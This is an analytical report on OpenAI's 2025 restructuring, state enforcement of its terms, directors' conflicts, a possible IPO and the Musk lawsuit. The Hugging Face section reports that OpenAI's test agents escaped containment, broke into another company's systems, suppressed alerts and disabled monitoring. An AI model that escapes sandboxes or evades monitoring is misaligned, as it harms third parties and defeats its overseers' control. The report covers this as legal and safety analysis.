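| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
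|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit control | Managed the company | None | Approves safety and security decisions, appoints directors and can remove them |
| Attorney-general oversight | Yes, through the nonprofit's management role | No | Covers the nonprofit's remaining powers and compliance with the states' terms |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Required |
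| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop and assist a rival | Yes | Not by default | Yes, through the OpenAI Charter |

The biggest loss on this list concerns AGI. OpenAI had reserved AGI technology for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded it. This left open the option of not selling AGI at all if that was best for humanity. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write the assessment, called the change a "poignant loss" in a November 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. He still considered the concessions the states obtained a significant win compared with the original plan.

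The attorneys general may also supervise OpenAI more actively than before, even though the nonprofit they oversee has less power. Not For Private Gain reasoned that they now have specific promises to check and regular meetings at which to ask about them. They could have intervened more widely under the old structure, but nothing required OpenAI to keep them informed in this way.

The people CalMatters interviewed were more doubtful. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the terms gave the safety committee a "pretty active role", but said its value would depend on who sat on it and how close they were to OpenAI. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at the company, wanted the committee to be more independent. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in the shared boards. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked what safeguards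 would keep the Foundation independent.

OpenAI's lawyers relied on the nonprofit's power over appointments in their May 2025 letter to Bonta. The nonprofit kept that power, but this does not resolve Bell's objection, which is about the people who hold it.

Jennings answered doubts about enforcement by telling the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", and Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on the company. Those assurances matter because the terms leave so much to the attorneys general. Neither official publicly explained why they had accepted nearly identical boards. They may have been unable to get more, or may have thought that a board of outsiders would know too little to supervise the company.

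Public Citizen rejected the deal altogether. In *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, the group's Robert Weissman predicted that the Foundation would act like an ordinary corporate foundation, doing some good work but never opposing OpenAI's business interests. He also considered the nonprofit's control illusory. Kolter's later testimony about delayed models is at least some evidence against that view, although a few delays are compatible with Weissman's broader complaint.

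Weissman repeated Public Citizen's call for dissolution, with the nonprofit's shares and the value of its control going to new charities. Because Bonta reserved his rights, the memorandum does not clearly rule out a future suit seeking dissolution. But he would need to show more than the overlap between the boards, because he knew about it when he agreed not to object.

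## Have the states been able to enforce those terms?

So far the states have relied mainly on other laws. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company's systems, the first serious test of the safety terms. California responded with subpoenas and a lawsuit under its consumer-protection and public-nuisance laws, and Delaware also served a subpoena. OpenAI kept the clearest of its governance promises in the first year, at least as written. Many of the others are too vague, or concern matters too private, for outsiders to tell whether it kept them.

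### What OpenAI did in the first year

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain named five indicators that would show whether OpenAI was using its new structure to advance the charity's mission. The fullest public review of what followed is the *OpenAI Report Card* of October 2026. Campaigners wrote it and graded OpenAI partly on what they thought the deal should achieve, so the facts they collected are more useful than the grades.

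The states had given the Foundation a year to find a second director who would stay off the PBC's board. Paul Christiano took that seat on September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline.

The Report Card suggests that his appointment was a public-relations move during an uproar over safety. The deadline explains the timing just as well, because the Foundation had to fill the seat by late October whatever happened in July. The critics have a better point about the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, who had joined both boards earlier, in July, although the published terms allowed the Foundation to keep them off the PBC's board. But OpenAI kept its promise, and the attorneys general would have needed to negotiate a stricter one to have a breach to pursue.

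The promises to meet and report are harder to judge. Senior PBC officials must be available to meet with California every quarter, but the public doesn't see those meetings, and an official can attend one without revealing much. The PBC's first annual report on its mission was due by about the end of October 2026. The report mainly has to show progress toward the mission, and a company with popular products can nearly always describe some.

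The Foundation must also give the Safety and Security Committee adequate staff and resources. Not For Private Gain doubted from the start that a handful of part-time directors could do the committee's work. The Report Card says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. It dates the closures to after the restructuring in one place but spreads them over roughly two years in another, so some probably came before the deal. The teams belonged to the company, not the committee, but part-time directors depend on the company's safety staff for much of what they know. OpenAI could therefore weaken the committee by cutting those staff without clearly breaking any promise about the committee.

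The critics' complaint that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is weaker. OpenAI changed the description of the nonprofit's mission in its tax filings, but the certificate of incorporation sets a corporation's legal purpose, and a judge would start there. Since 2020, the central aim in OpenAI's certificate has been to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The new description may reflect the board's priorities, and an attorney general could reasonably ask about it, but it would be a poor basis for a lawsuit.

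### Directors' stakes in OpenAI's business partners

Evidence from *Musk v. Altman* drew attention to a different problem. Several of OpenAI's leaders have interests in companies that do business with it.

The largest deal in the Report Card is a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, which OpenAI signed about two months after the California memorandum. Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held Cerebras shares. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion-energy company that was in talks to sell power to OpenAI. In total, he holds more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that have dealt with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an AI company that partners commercially with OpenAI.

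The critics call this a pattern of self-dealing. The shareholdings do create conflicts of interest, but Delaware law allows deals with insiders if informed, independent directors approve them or the terms are fair. The size of the Cerebras contract and the list of shareholders aren't enough to challenge it. A state would also need to know who voted for the contract, what they knew about their colleagues' shares, and whether OpenAI could have bought similar computing power for less.

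The charity's position makes such a case harder still. The PBC, not the Foundation, buys the chips and the power. If the PBC overpaid, the Foundation would bear the loss as a shareholder, at about 26 cents of each dollar based on its stake at closing. An attorney general could argue that the Foundation's directors should have used their control to prevent the loss. But most of them also sit on the PBC's board, so the state would be asking them to account for a decision they may have made themselves.

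Other officials have pursued the conflicts in ways that don't depend on the promises OpenAI made in 2025. According to the Report Card, the House Oversight Committee in Congress opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share offerings, to examine Altman's dealings.

### The Hugging Face attack

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data or the availability of its services.

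The attack is directly relevant to what the states had negotiated. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the two states' agreements. In its view, the most important is the rule that the PBC's directors must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions.

Alabama, which had no part in those agreements, acted before California did. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. Delaware had served one by early November, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

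Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16. He filed in San Francisco Superior Court, the court that the memorandum names for disputes over its terms.

#### What California alleges

California's central claim is that OpenAI falsely told the public it tested its models under strict control. In the complaint, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The state also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies.

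Bonta treats the attack as part of a larger problem. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told his investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The difference is one of the more concrete allegations in the case, though it may not prove deception, since a company could have a defensible reason for disclosing only serious incidents. OpenAI would still have to explain how it chose which incidents to disclose.

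Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two of them. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Citing such admissions makes the state's case easier to prove, but it could also make other labs more reluctant to publish bad news about their models.

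#### Did OpenAI cooperate?

According to the complaint, OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation. The California Attorney General says the company answered the state's subpoenas with a small amount of public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, gave Boone a different account, saying the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. He cited technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions. He also objected that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major lab had identified.

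Bonta sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena, which isn't long for a company to produce internal records about dozens of incidents. But listing the incidents should have taken much less time than producing all the documents. Pusateri's comparison with other labs doesn't address this complaint, or the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

The dispute also shows a weakness in the 2025 terms. Regular meetings let California ask questions, but they are a poor substitute for a duty to report every serious safety incident with the records attached. The terms include no such duty, so Bonta had to use his ordinary investigative powers, and by his account even those had produced little.

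### Why California used consumer law

The complaint's caption cites only California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute. Its opening paragraphs do not mention the memorandum, the charity's assets or the duties of the Foundation's directors. They compare AI developers' responsibilities to those of "any business".

This choice is striking because Bonta's accusation closely matches the most important safety term. After the filing, he wrote in his newsletter that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If the PBC's directors did that knowingly, they probably broke the requirement to consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. But to prove it, the state would need evidence of what the directors knew and why they acted, whereas it can try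 to prove that the company misled the public without establishing either.

The two approaches also differ in whom they reach and what they offer the state:

| | The memorandum and charity law | Unfair-competition and nuisance law |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the state can sue most easily | The Foundation, which made the promises | The Foundation and the PBC |
| What the state has to show | A broken promise, or directors who neglected the mission | Unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, or a danger to rights the public shares |
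| Set penalty | None in the memorandum | $2,500 for each violation by each defendant |
| Other money | Compensation for harm to the charity | Restitution and surrender of profits from the violations |
| Main court order | Keep the promise or protect the charity's assets | Stop the practice and remove the danger |

A charity-law claim would also raise a dispute over which state's law applies, since the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. California's consumer law, by contrast, applies to business conduct in the state wherever a company is incorporated. Judges must also defer to directors' reasonable decisions, but they have no similar reason to defer to a company's misleading statements.

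Bonta may also have had a political reason. Claiming that OpenAI had broken the memorandum would have invited questions about why he accepted its terms a year earlier. Nothing public shows that this influenced him, and the legal advantages are enough to explain the decision.

#### What the penalties could amount to

The penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation per defendant for each of a million misled users, the total at the same rate would be $5 billion. The order to surrender profits could cost more than the penalties, but the state would have to show which profits came from unsafe testing. That will be difficult for experimental models that OpenAI was not yet selling.

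A large penalty would also fall partly on a charity. Any money the Foundation paid would come from charitable assets, and a payment by the PBC would reduce the value of the Foundation's shares. An order to change the company's testing would therefore serve the public better than a fine.

#### Where the case is vulnerable

The public-nuisance claim looks harder to prove than the deception claim. A public nuisance must interfere with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people, but the best-documented victim is a single company. California answers that OpenAI's agents have also attacked other targets, including public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health records. It argues that the testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. OpenAI can reply that its new safeguards have removed the danger, so the court may have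 to decide both what went wrong in July and how safe the testing is now.

Even a complete victory in a consumer case would change little about the Foundation's governance. A judge could order OpenAI to secure its test environments, but would have little reason to separate the two boards or strengthen the safety committee.

The lawsuit could still help a later charity case. If it proceeds, California can demand internal records and question witnesses under oath, which could reveal whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier escapes and what it did. Bonta reserved his rights in the memorandum, so he could use that evidence to argue that the Foundation broke its promises or neglected its mission. The Unfair Competition Law may offer another way to bring such claims, because its ban on "unlawful" practices lets plaintiffs sue over violations of other laws.

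Delaware may be better placed to bring a charity case, because its law governs the Foundation's directors and its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the charity's beneficiaries. So far, her subpoena is only a way to gather evidence. If she finds that directors ignored clear warnings, she could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to apply *Oberly v. Kirby*. Her case would be much weaker if she finds that they merely trusted the company's assurances.

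#### Other states have the same tools

Any state can use its consumer law against OpenAI, whether or not it supervises the charity. Florida sued on June 1, 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The complaint concerned the dangers of ChatGPT and named five OpenAI entities and Altman personally. Florida sought up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

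Later that month a coalition of 42 state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI, and New York subpoenaed records on advertising, user data and the treatment of minors, as Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating. By the time California sued, at least eight other states were already in court over alleged harm to ChatGPT users.

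California's lawsuit is hard to attribute to the 2025 terms, because Bonta could probably have brought much the same case if OpenAI had never been a charity.

### What a public share offering would change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. Stan gives its valuation as $852 billion. In October, the Report Card still described OpenAI as on a path to an IPO.

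A confidential filing lets the SEC review a draft before the public sees it. The company must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts formally marketing the shares. So the public, including the charity's supporters, could have only a few weeks to study the terms.

#### The Foundation's control

An IPO would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Public investors could buy most of the company, but the Foundation would still choose every director as long as it kept its Class N shares with their current rights. It would also keep its power to approve a merger or a change to the PBC's mission.

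New shares would, however, make it easier for other shareholders to remove a director the Foundation supported. Assuming one vote per share, removal would have taken about 90% of their votes at closing. It would take about 83% if the Foundation's stake fell to 20%, and about 74% if it fell to 10%. The other shareholders could then remove directors they disliked, but could not easily take over the board, because the Foundation would choose the replacements.

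Pressure on the directors may matter more than these votes. A listed company's share price is public, and halting a valuable product could make it fall the same day. The Foundation would lose money too, because it holds so much of its wealth in the company's stock. The rule on safety decisions protects directors who accept such a loss, but it doesn't make them willing to accept it.

#### Notice to the states

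California does not list a share offering among the changes that require 21 days' notice. If the Foundation kept control and the mission stayed the same, OpenAI could probably go public without formally notifying Bonta under the memorandum. It would have to notify him if the offering materially reduced the Class N shares' rights. Delaware's requirement is broader, covering advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Jennings could argue that this includes an IPO that rewrites the company's certificate or voting rules.

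California's ordinary notice rule for charities probably wouldn't apply to an IPO either. It covers a charity that disposes of substantially all its assets, whereas in most IPOs the company sells new shares. The rule might apply if the Foundation sold most of its own stake.

The offering would hardly surprise Bonta and Jennings, since the press reported the confidential filing within days. But without formal notice, California would have no guaranteed time to review the offering and could not charge the Foundation for experts.

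#### What the public would learn

An IPO would improve disclosure of OpenAI leaders' financial interests in the company's deals. Federal rules require a company going public to describe deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director or senior executive has a material interest. OpenAI would have to describe contracts such as the one with Cerebras if its leaders' interests in them were material. Investors could sue over false statements in the offering documents, which gives the company a strong reason to be accurate. The attorneys general could also use the documents to check what OpenAI had told them in private.

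But an IPO would also make the 2025 deal harder to undo, because a court that hesitates to take shares from OpenAI's present investors would hesitate even more once pension funds and small savers had bought them. That is a good reason to act early. In a May letter, which the Economic Security Project summarized, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to complete the independent valuation before the offering.

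### After the November 2026 elections

Both attorney-general offices were on the ballot in November 2026, for terms that begin in January 2027. Jennings was still attorney general on November 12, when she announced a court ruling in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings wins ruling protecting voters’ private information* (2026), and Bonta was still in office on November 22, when he wrote about the OpenAI lawsuit.

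A change of attorney general would not cancel the memorandum or end the lawsuit. It could change how aggressively the state acts, because each attorney general can settle cases and decide which of OpenAI's promises to investigate.

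## Who besides an attorney general can sue?

Very few people can. In California, a charity's directors, its voting members and people with a legal interest in its assets can sue over those assets. Some donors can too, though courts disagree about which. Nearly everyone else needs the attorney general's permission. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million, brought the main private challenge to its restructuring and lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law.

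### Why most people can't sue

A plaintiff needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Shareholders who think directors have wasted a company's money can sue on the company's behalf, since they bear part of the loss. A charity has beneficiaries instead of shareholders. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, so anyone could sue if every beneficiary had standing.

If anyone could sue, charities would have to spend donated money defending themselves against people who merely dislike how they work. Two plaintiffs could also demand opposite things in the public's name. In federal court, Article III of the Constitution also requires plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own.

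People without standing can still complain to an attorney general or advise a court in someone else's case. Twelve former OpenAI employees did the latter in April 2025, when they offered a brief supporting Musk.

### The exceptions in California

In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), a minority of a college's trustees sued to stop the majority from turning it into a conventional medical school. The Supreme Court of California let them sue, holding that anyone with a "sufficient special interest" in a charitable trust could sue to enforce it. The court saw "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power", as Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers noted in a ruling on Musk's case, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026). It wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public, but trustees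 are few and already responsible for running the charity.

The legislature later wrote a list of its own. Section 5142 of the California Corporations Code lets these people sue over a breach of a charitable trust:

- **The charity itself, or a member suing in its name.** A member here is someone with voting rights, not a person who pays for a museum pass. OpenAI, whose directors chose their own successors, had no such outside members.
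- **A director or officer.** One is enough, and he or she doesn't need the rest of the board to agree.
- **A person with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets.** A donor has a reversionary interest if the gift comes back when the charity breaks its conditions.
- **A relator.** This is a private party whom the attorney general authorizes to sue. The attorney general keeps control of the case, and the relator normally pays for it.

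In every case except a relator's, the plaintiff must notify the attorney general, who may join in.

Directors are the most useful plaintiffs on this list because they can see the contracts and board papers, but a board can vote them out. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), a director of a San Diego foundation sued her colleagues for self-dealing, and the board then did not re-elect her. The Supreme Court of California held that she could continue the case. Otherwise, directors accused of wrongdoing could have ended the lawsuit by voting out the plaintiff.

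The *Turner* rule protects only directors who sue while they are still in office. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and left OpenAI's board within days, when he returned. Even if this California rule had applied to OpenAI, they would have had to sue during those few days to use it.

### Delaware's narrower rule

Delaware relies more on its attorney general. The state's corporation law lets members of a nonprofit sue on its behalf, much as shareholders can sue for a company, but if a charity has no members, nobody can use this right.

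Dissenting directors are also in a weaker position. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director bring such a suit for an ordinary company, reasoning that the company's stockholders could already sue. A director of a charity without members could argue that the charity has no equivalent of stockholders, but a judge might answer that the attorney general fills that role. It therefore matters a great deal which state's rule applies to a Delaware charity based in California.

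### Musk's donations and claims

Musk gave OpenAI $5 million a quarter during parts of 2016 and 2017 and paid $12.7 million of its office rent until September 2020. Gonzalez Rogers put the total at about $38 million, based on a record the two sides largely accepted. Earlier accounts gave higher figures, including $44 million in reports of his complaint and about $45 million in Fortune (2025).

Elon Musk resigned from OpenAI's board in February 2018, after the founders argued about how to raise money and who would control a for-profit company. He sued OpenAI in a California state court on February 29, 2024, withdrew that case, and filed a new one in federal court on August 5.

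The judge split the federal case into two phases. Most of the antitrust claims, along with the false-advertising claim and OpenAI's counterclaims, went into the second. The first phase was about the charity. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of four things:

- breach of a charitable trust
- fraud, by promising to stay a nonprofit while planning otherwise
- constructive fraud, a related claim based on a breach of a duty of trust
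- unjust enrichment, or keeping a benefit unfairly obtained at his expense

He also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI's leaders breach their duties.

### The March 2025 injunction ruling

In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request to halt OpenAI's restructuring before trial. The main question was whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, because without one he had no standing to challenge the plan. If they had created a trust, she wrote, "the balance of equities would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", and Fortune reported that she would have been inclined to block the restructuring.

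The judge offered an early trial, and Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff accepted, saying he looked forward to a jury trial (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). Her statement in the ruling was conditional and depended on a fact she had not decided. Some observers still took the ruling as a warning to OpenAI, and the podcast host Rob Wiblin, quoted in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, read too much into it when he thought the judge had seemed "very sympathetic to Musk". But OpenAI did have reason to worry about a trial, and two months later it dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, although Altman gave other reasons.

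California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, so Musk had to rely on his own standing.

### Can a donor enforce a charity's purpose?

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) moved for summary judgment, which would decide claims without a trial. It argued that Musk had no standing, that no charitable trust existed, and that his fraud claims were filed too late. Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion on January 15, 2026. Her order is the most detailed ruling so far on who can enforce an AI charity's purpose, and it favored Musk on nearly every standing issue.

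#### Donors

The Restatements of Trusts are influential summaries of the law written by legal scholars, judges and practicing lawyers. The 1959 version of the relevant section says a charitable trust's settlor, the person who created it, can't sue to enforce it. The 2012 version says a settlor can. OpenAI argued that California courts had never adopted the change. Gonzalez Rogers answered that California courts routinely follow the newer Restatement and don't need to adopt it phrase by phrase.

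She also relied on *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), in which a donor had endowed a university chair in heart and chest surgery. The donor could sue when the university allegedly failed to appoint someone qualified. But that donor had a detailed agreement that would move the money to another medical school if the university broke the conditions. Musk's case is harder because he had emails and conversations rather than such an agreement, and an appeals court could reasonably disagree with her.

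#### Gifts through an intermediary

Musk donated to OpenAI partly through YC.org, which accepted donations for OpenAI before OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and partly through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction, but the fund's sponsor then owns the money and isn't legally bound to follow the donor's advice about where to send it. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up any interest in what happened to the money.

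Gonzalez Rogers disagreed because the funds had sent the money to OpenAI as Musk advised, and Musk was suing OpenAI, not a fund. According to the order on FindLaw, the opposite rule would have made many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. Many wealthy donors give through such funds, so this part of the ruling could matter well beyond OpenAI.

#### A Delaware charity in a California court

OpenAI also argued that section 5142 did not apply to it, because Delaware law governs a Delaware corporation's internal affairs. Gonzalez Rogers held that California's standing rule applied because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, had its headquarters there, and had allegedly broken its duties there.

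The *Petition for Attorney General Action* had made the same argument. The judge addressed it in a footnote about standing, not the duties Delaware directors owe their charity. The footnote is still the critics' best authority for applying California law.

The judge read section 5142 broadly. The statute's short list of who can sue includes people with a "contractual" interest, but not donors in general. She found it enough that Musk had a special interest and an "arguable quasi-contractual interest". If other courts agree, the statute will exclude far fewer people than its wording suggests.

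#### Was there a trust?

Under the Restatement, a gift to a charity can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he gave to OpenAI on the conditions that it stay a nonprofit and that its technology be open source. The judge left it to the trial to establish whether he had set those conditions.

She also found enough evidence of possible deception for the fraud claims to continue. In September 2017 Musk had told his co-founders to continue as a nonprofit or do without his money, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him [Musk]". He also wrote that if they became a benefit corporation three months after promising to stay a nonprofit, "then it was a lie".

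The judge rejected two smaller claims against Microsoft but let the main one proceed. Microsoft's chief technology officer had written in 2018 that he couldn't imagine OpenAI's big donors had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". The judge found that this and other evidence raised a real question about what Microsoft knew.

### The trial

The trial began on April 27, 2026, in Oakland. OpenAI (2026) had filed its objections to Musk's revised list of remedies 17 days earlier. Musk was now asking the court to send any money to OpenAI's charity, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the for-profit structure. As much as $150 billion was at stake, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

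By the time of the verdict, Musk's claims against OpenAI had narrowed to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. His lawyer Steven Molo told the jury, "You can't steal a charity," and compared the 2019 company to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos (Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026)). Musk's side tried to show that his gifts had conditions by producing his 2015 reply to Altman's request for $30 million over five years. Musk had written "Let's discuss governance" because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. The phrase shows that he cared about control of OpenAI, but it is a vague basis for a legally binding trust.

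OpenAI's lawyers said Musk's gifts had no conditions attached. They said he had supported a for-profit company as long as he could control it, and sued only after OpenAI succeeded and he had founded a competitor, xAI. They also pointed to the nonprofit's stake in the business, then worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). The value of that stake is good evidence against the claim that OpenAI's leaders stripped the charity of its assets, but weaker evidence against the claim that they changed its purpose.

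Gonzalez Rogers kept the dangers of AI out of the case as far as she could. She called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was complaining about the risks of a for-profit AI company while building one.

#### When should Musk have known?

Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment. Each period started when he knew, or with reasonable diligence should have known, about the harm. Based on the date of the federal filing, the jury had to consider what he could have known by August 2021 for the first claim and by August 2022 for the second.

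| Date | What Musk knew, said or received |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Began to suspect he was "being swindled", as he later testified |
| August 2018 | Received draft terms for the for-profit company |
| March 2019 | Received a draft announcement of the company, and asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it |
| September 2020 | Wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft" |
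| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that he couldn't see the full breach until the Microsoft deal of 2023. The deal capped what Microsoft could collect at $60 billion, but the cap would rise by 20% a year from January 2025, doubling in about four years. He said the limits on investors' profits had become meaningless.

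He had some support for this. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him how high the 2019 profit cap was or told him that the nonprofit had moved "substantially all" its intellectual property to the company. Under the cap, investors would have collected more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received the excess.

But the September 2020 post was very damaging, because a person who believes that a company has captured a charity has good reason to start asking questions. He wrote it 11 months before the August 2021 cutoff, and it would still have come before the cutoff if the limitations period had stopped running when he first sued in state court.

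The jurors deliberated for less than two hours on May 18 and unanimously found that both claims were filed too late. A hearing on what OpenAI might have to pay had begun that morning, and the clerk interrupted Musk's damages expert to tell the judge that the jury had finished.

### What the verdict decided

The jury was advisory, so the decision was the judge's. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding as the court's own. She dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft, and said a brief written ruling would follow.

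The court decided only that Musk had waited too long. It did not decide whether his donations had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached one, or whether the October 2025 recapitalization was lawful. The jurors did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk's own misconduct should have barred his claims. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the outcome substantive rather than technical, saying it showed that Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. The jury may well have believed that, but it answered only the timing questions on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

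Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that Musk would have difficulty, because the date he learned of the harm is a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's factual findings.

The advisory jury gives Musk a small opening on appeal. Its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). Federal rules require the judge to make her own findings, and a very short ruling might leave the appeals court with too little to review. Musk could also argue that she misstated the law on when the limitations period starts.

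An appeal would be risky for donors in general because OpenAI could defend its victory on any ground in the record, including standing. The Ninth Circuit might then reject the January ruling that let Musk sue.

The verdict does not prevent an attorney general from suing over the same events, because neither state was a party to Musk's case.

### Harm that takes years to notice

The time limit for suing doesn't start to run until a plaintiff could reasonably have discovered the misconduct. Musk's complaint that the judge had given out a "free license to loot charities if you can keep the looting quiet", in a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), is therefore wrong about completely hidden misconduct. His complaint is stronger when disclosure is partial. A charity can announce a new subsidiary without saying what it transferred or at what price, and the announcement may be enough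 to make a careful donor suspicious.

A donor who sues at that stage may have too little evidence to win, but one who waits for more may miss the deadline to sue. Brockman's notes and the Microsoft email came out only because Musk had sued and could demand documents. Attorneys general have less excuse for missing the signs, since they can demand a charity's records without filing a lawsuit.

California gives its attorney general much more time. Under section 12596 of the Government Code, the attorney general can sue to enforce a charitable trust or recover a charity's property within ten years after the claim arises. If a claim over OpenAI's first for-profit company arose in March 2019, California could bring it until March 2029, and it could bring a claim over the October 2025 recapitalization until October 2035. Bonta's conditional promise not to oppose the recapitalization is a bigger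 obstacle to a suit than the deadline.

The ten-year rule refers to actions "brought by the Attorney General". A relator could argue that this includes a suit the attorney general authorizes, but a donor suing independently could not make that argument. Delaware's Court of Chancery applies a more flexible test to private suits, asking whether the plaintiff delayed unreasonably and whether the delay hurt the other side. It usually uses three years as a benchmark.

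Giving everyone ten years to sue would have drawbacks. Witnesses forget, and investors and employees rely on a structure being valid. Microsoft, for example, had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023. A better reform might be to start the time limit for donors' lawsuits only when the charity publishes what it transferred, who received it and how it set the price. Charities would then have a reason to disclose more, and investors would know when the risk of a lawsuit had passed.

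### Should more people be able to sue?

The main argument for wider standing is that attorneys general have too few staff to supervise every charity. The *Holt* court recognized in 1964 that relying on them alone was impractical. A private plaintiff can also pay for work that a state can't afford. Musk lost, but his lawsuit made public the evidence about delayed models and directors' outside stakes.

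The same case shows why courts are cautious. Musk owned a direct competitor and offered to buy the nonprofit's assets while the lawsuit was pending. A rival can benefit from the delay and expense of a lawsuit even if it loses, and may learn confidential information. It can also seek remedies that would hurt the charity. Undoing the for-profit structure might have restored OpenAI's original purpose, but it could have destroyed much of the value of the nonprofit's stake.

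If a private plaintiff could recover money only for the charity, as Musk eventually proposed, people would have less reason to sue for personal gain, but a competitor who mainly wants to cause delay could still sue. The failed California ballot initiative would instead have given private plaintiffs a share of the money recovered. That share would attract capable lawyers, but for a charity with assets worth more than $100 billion, it would also attract many weak claims.

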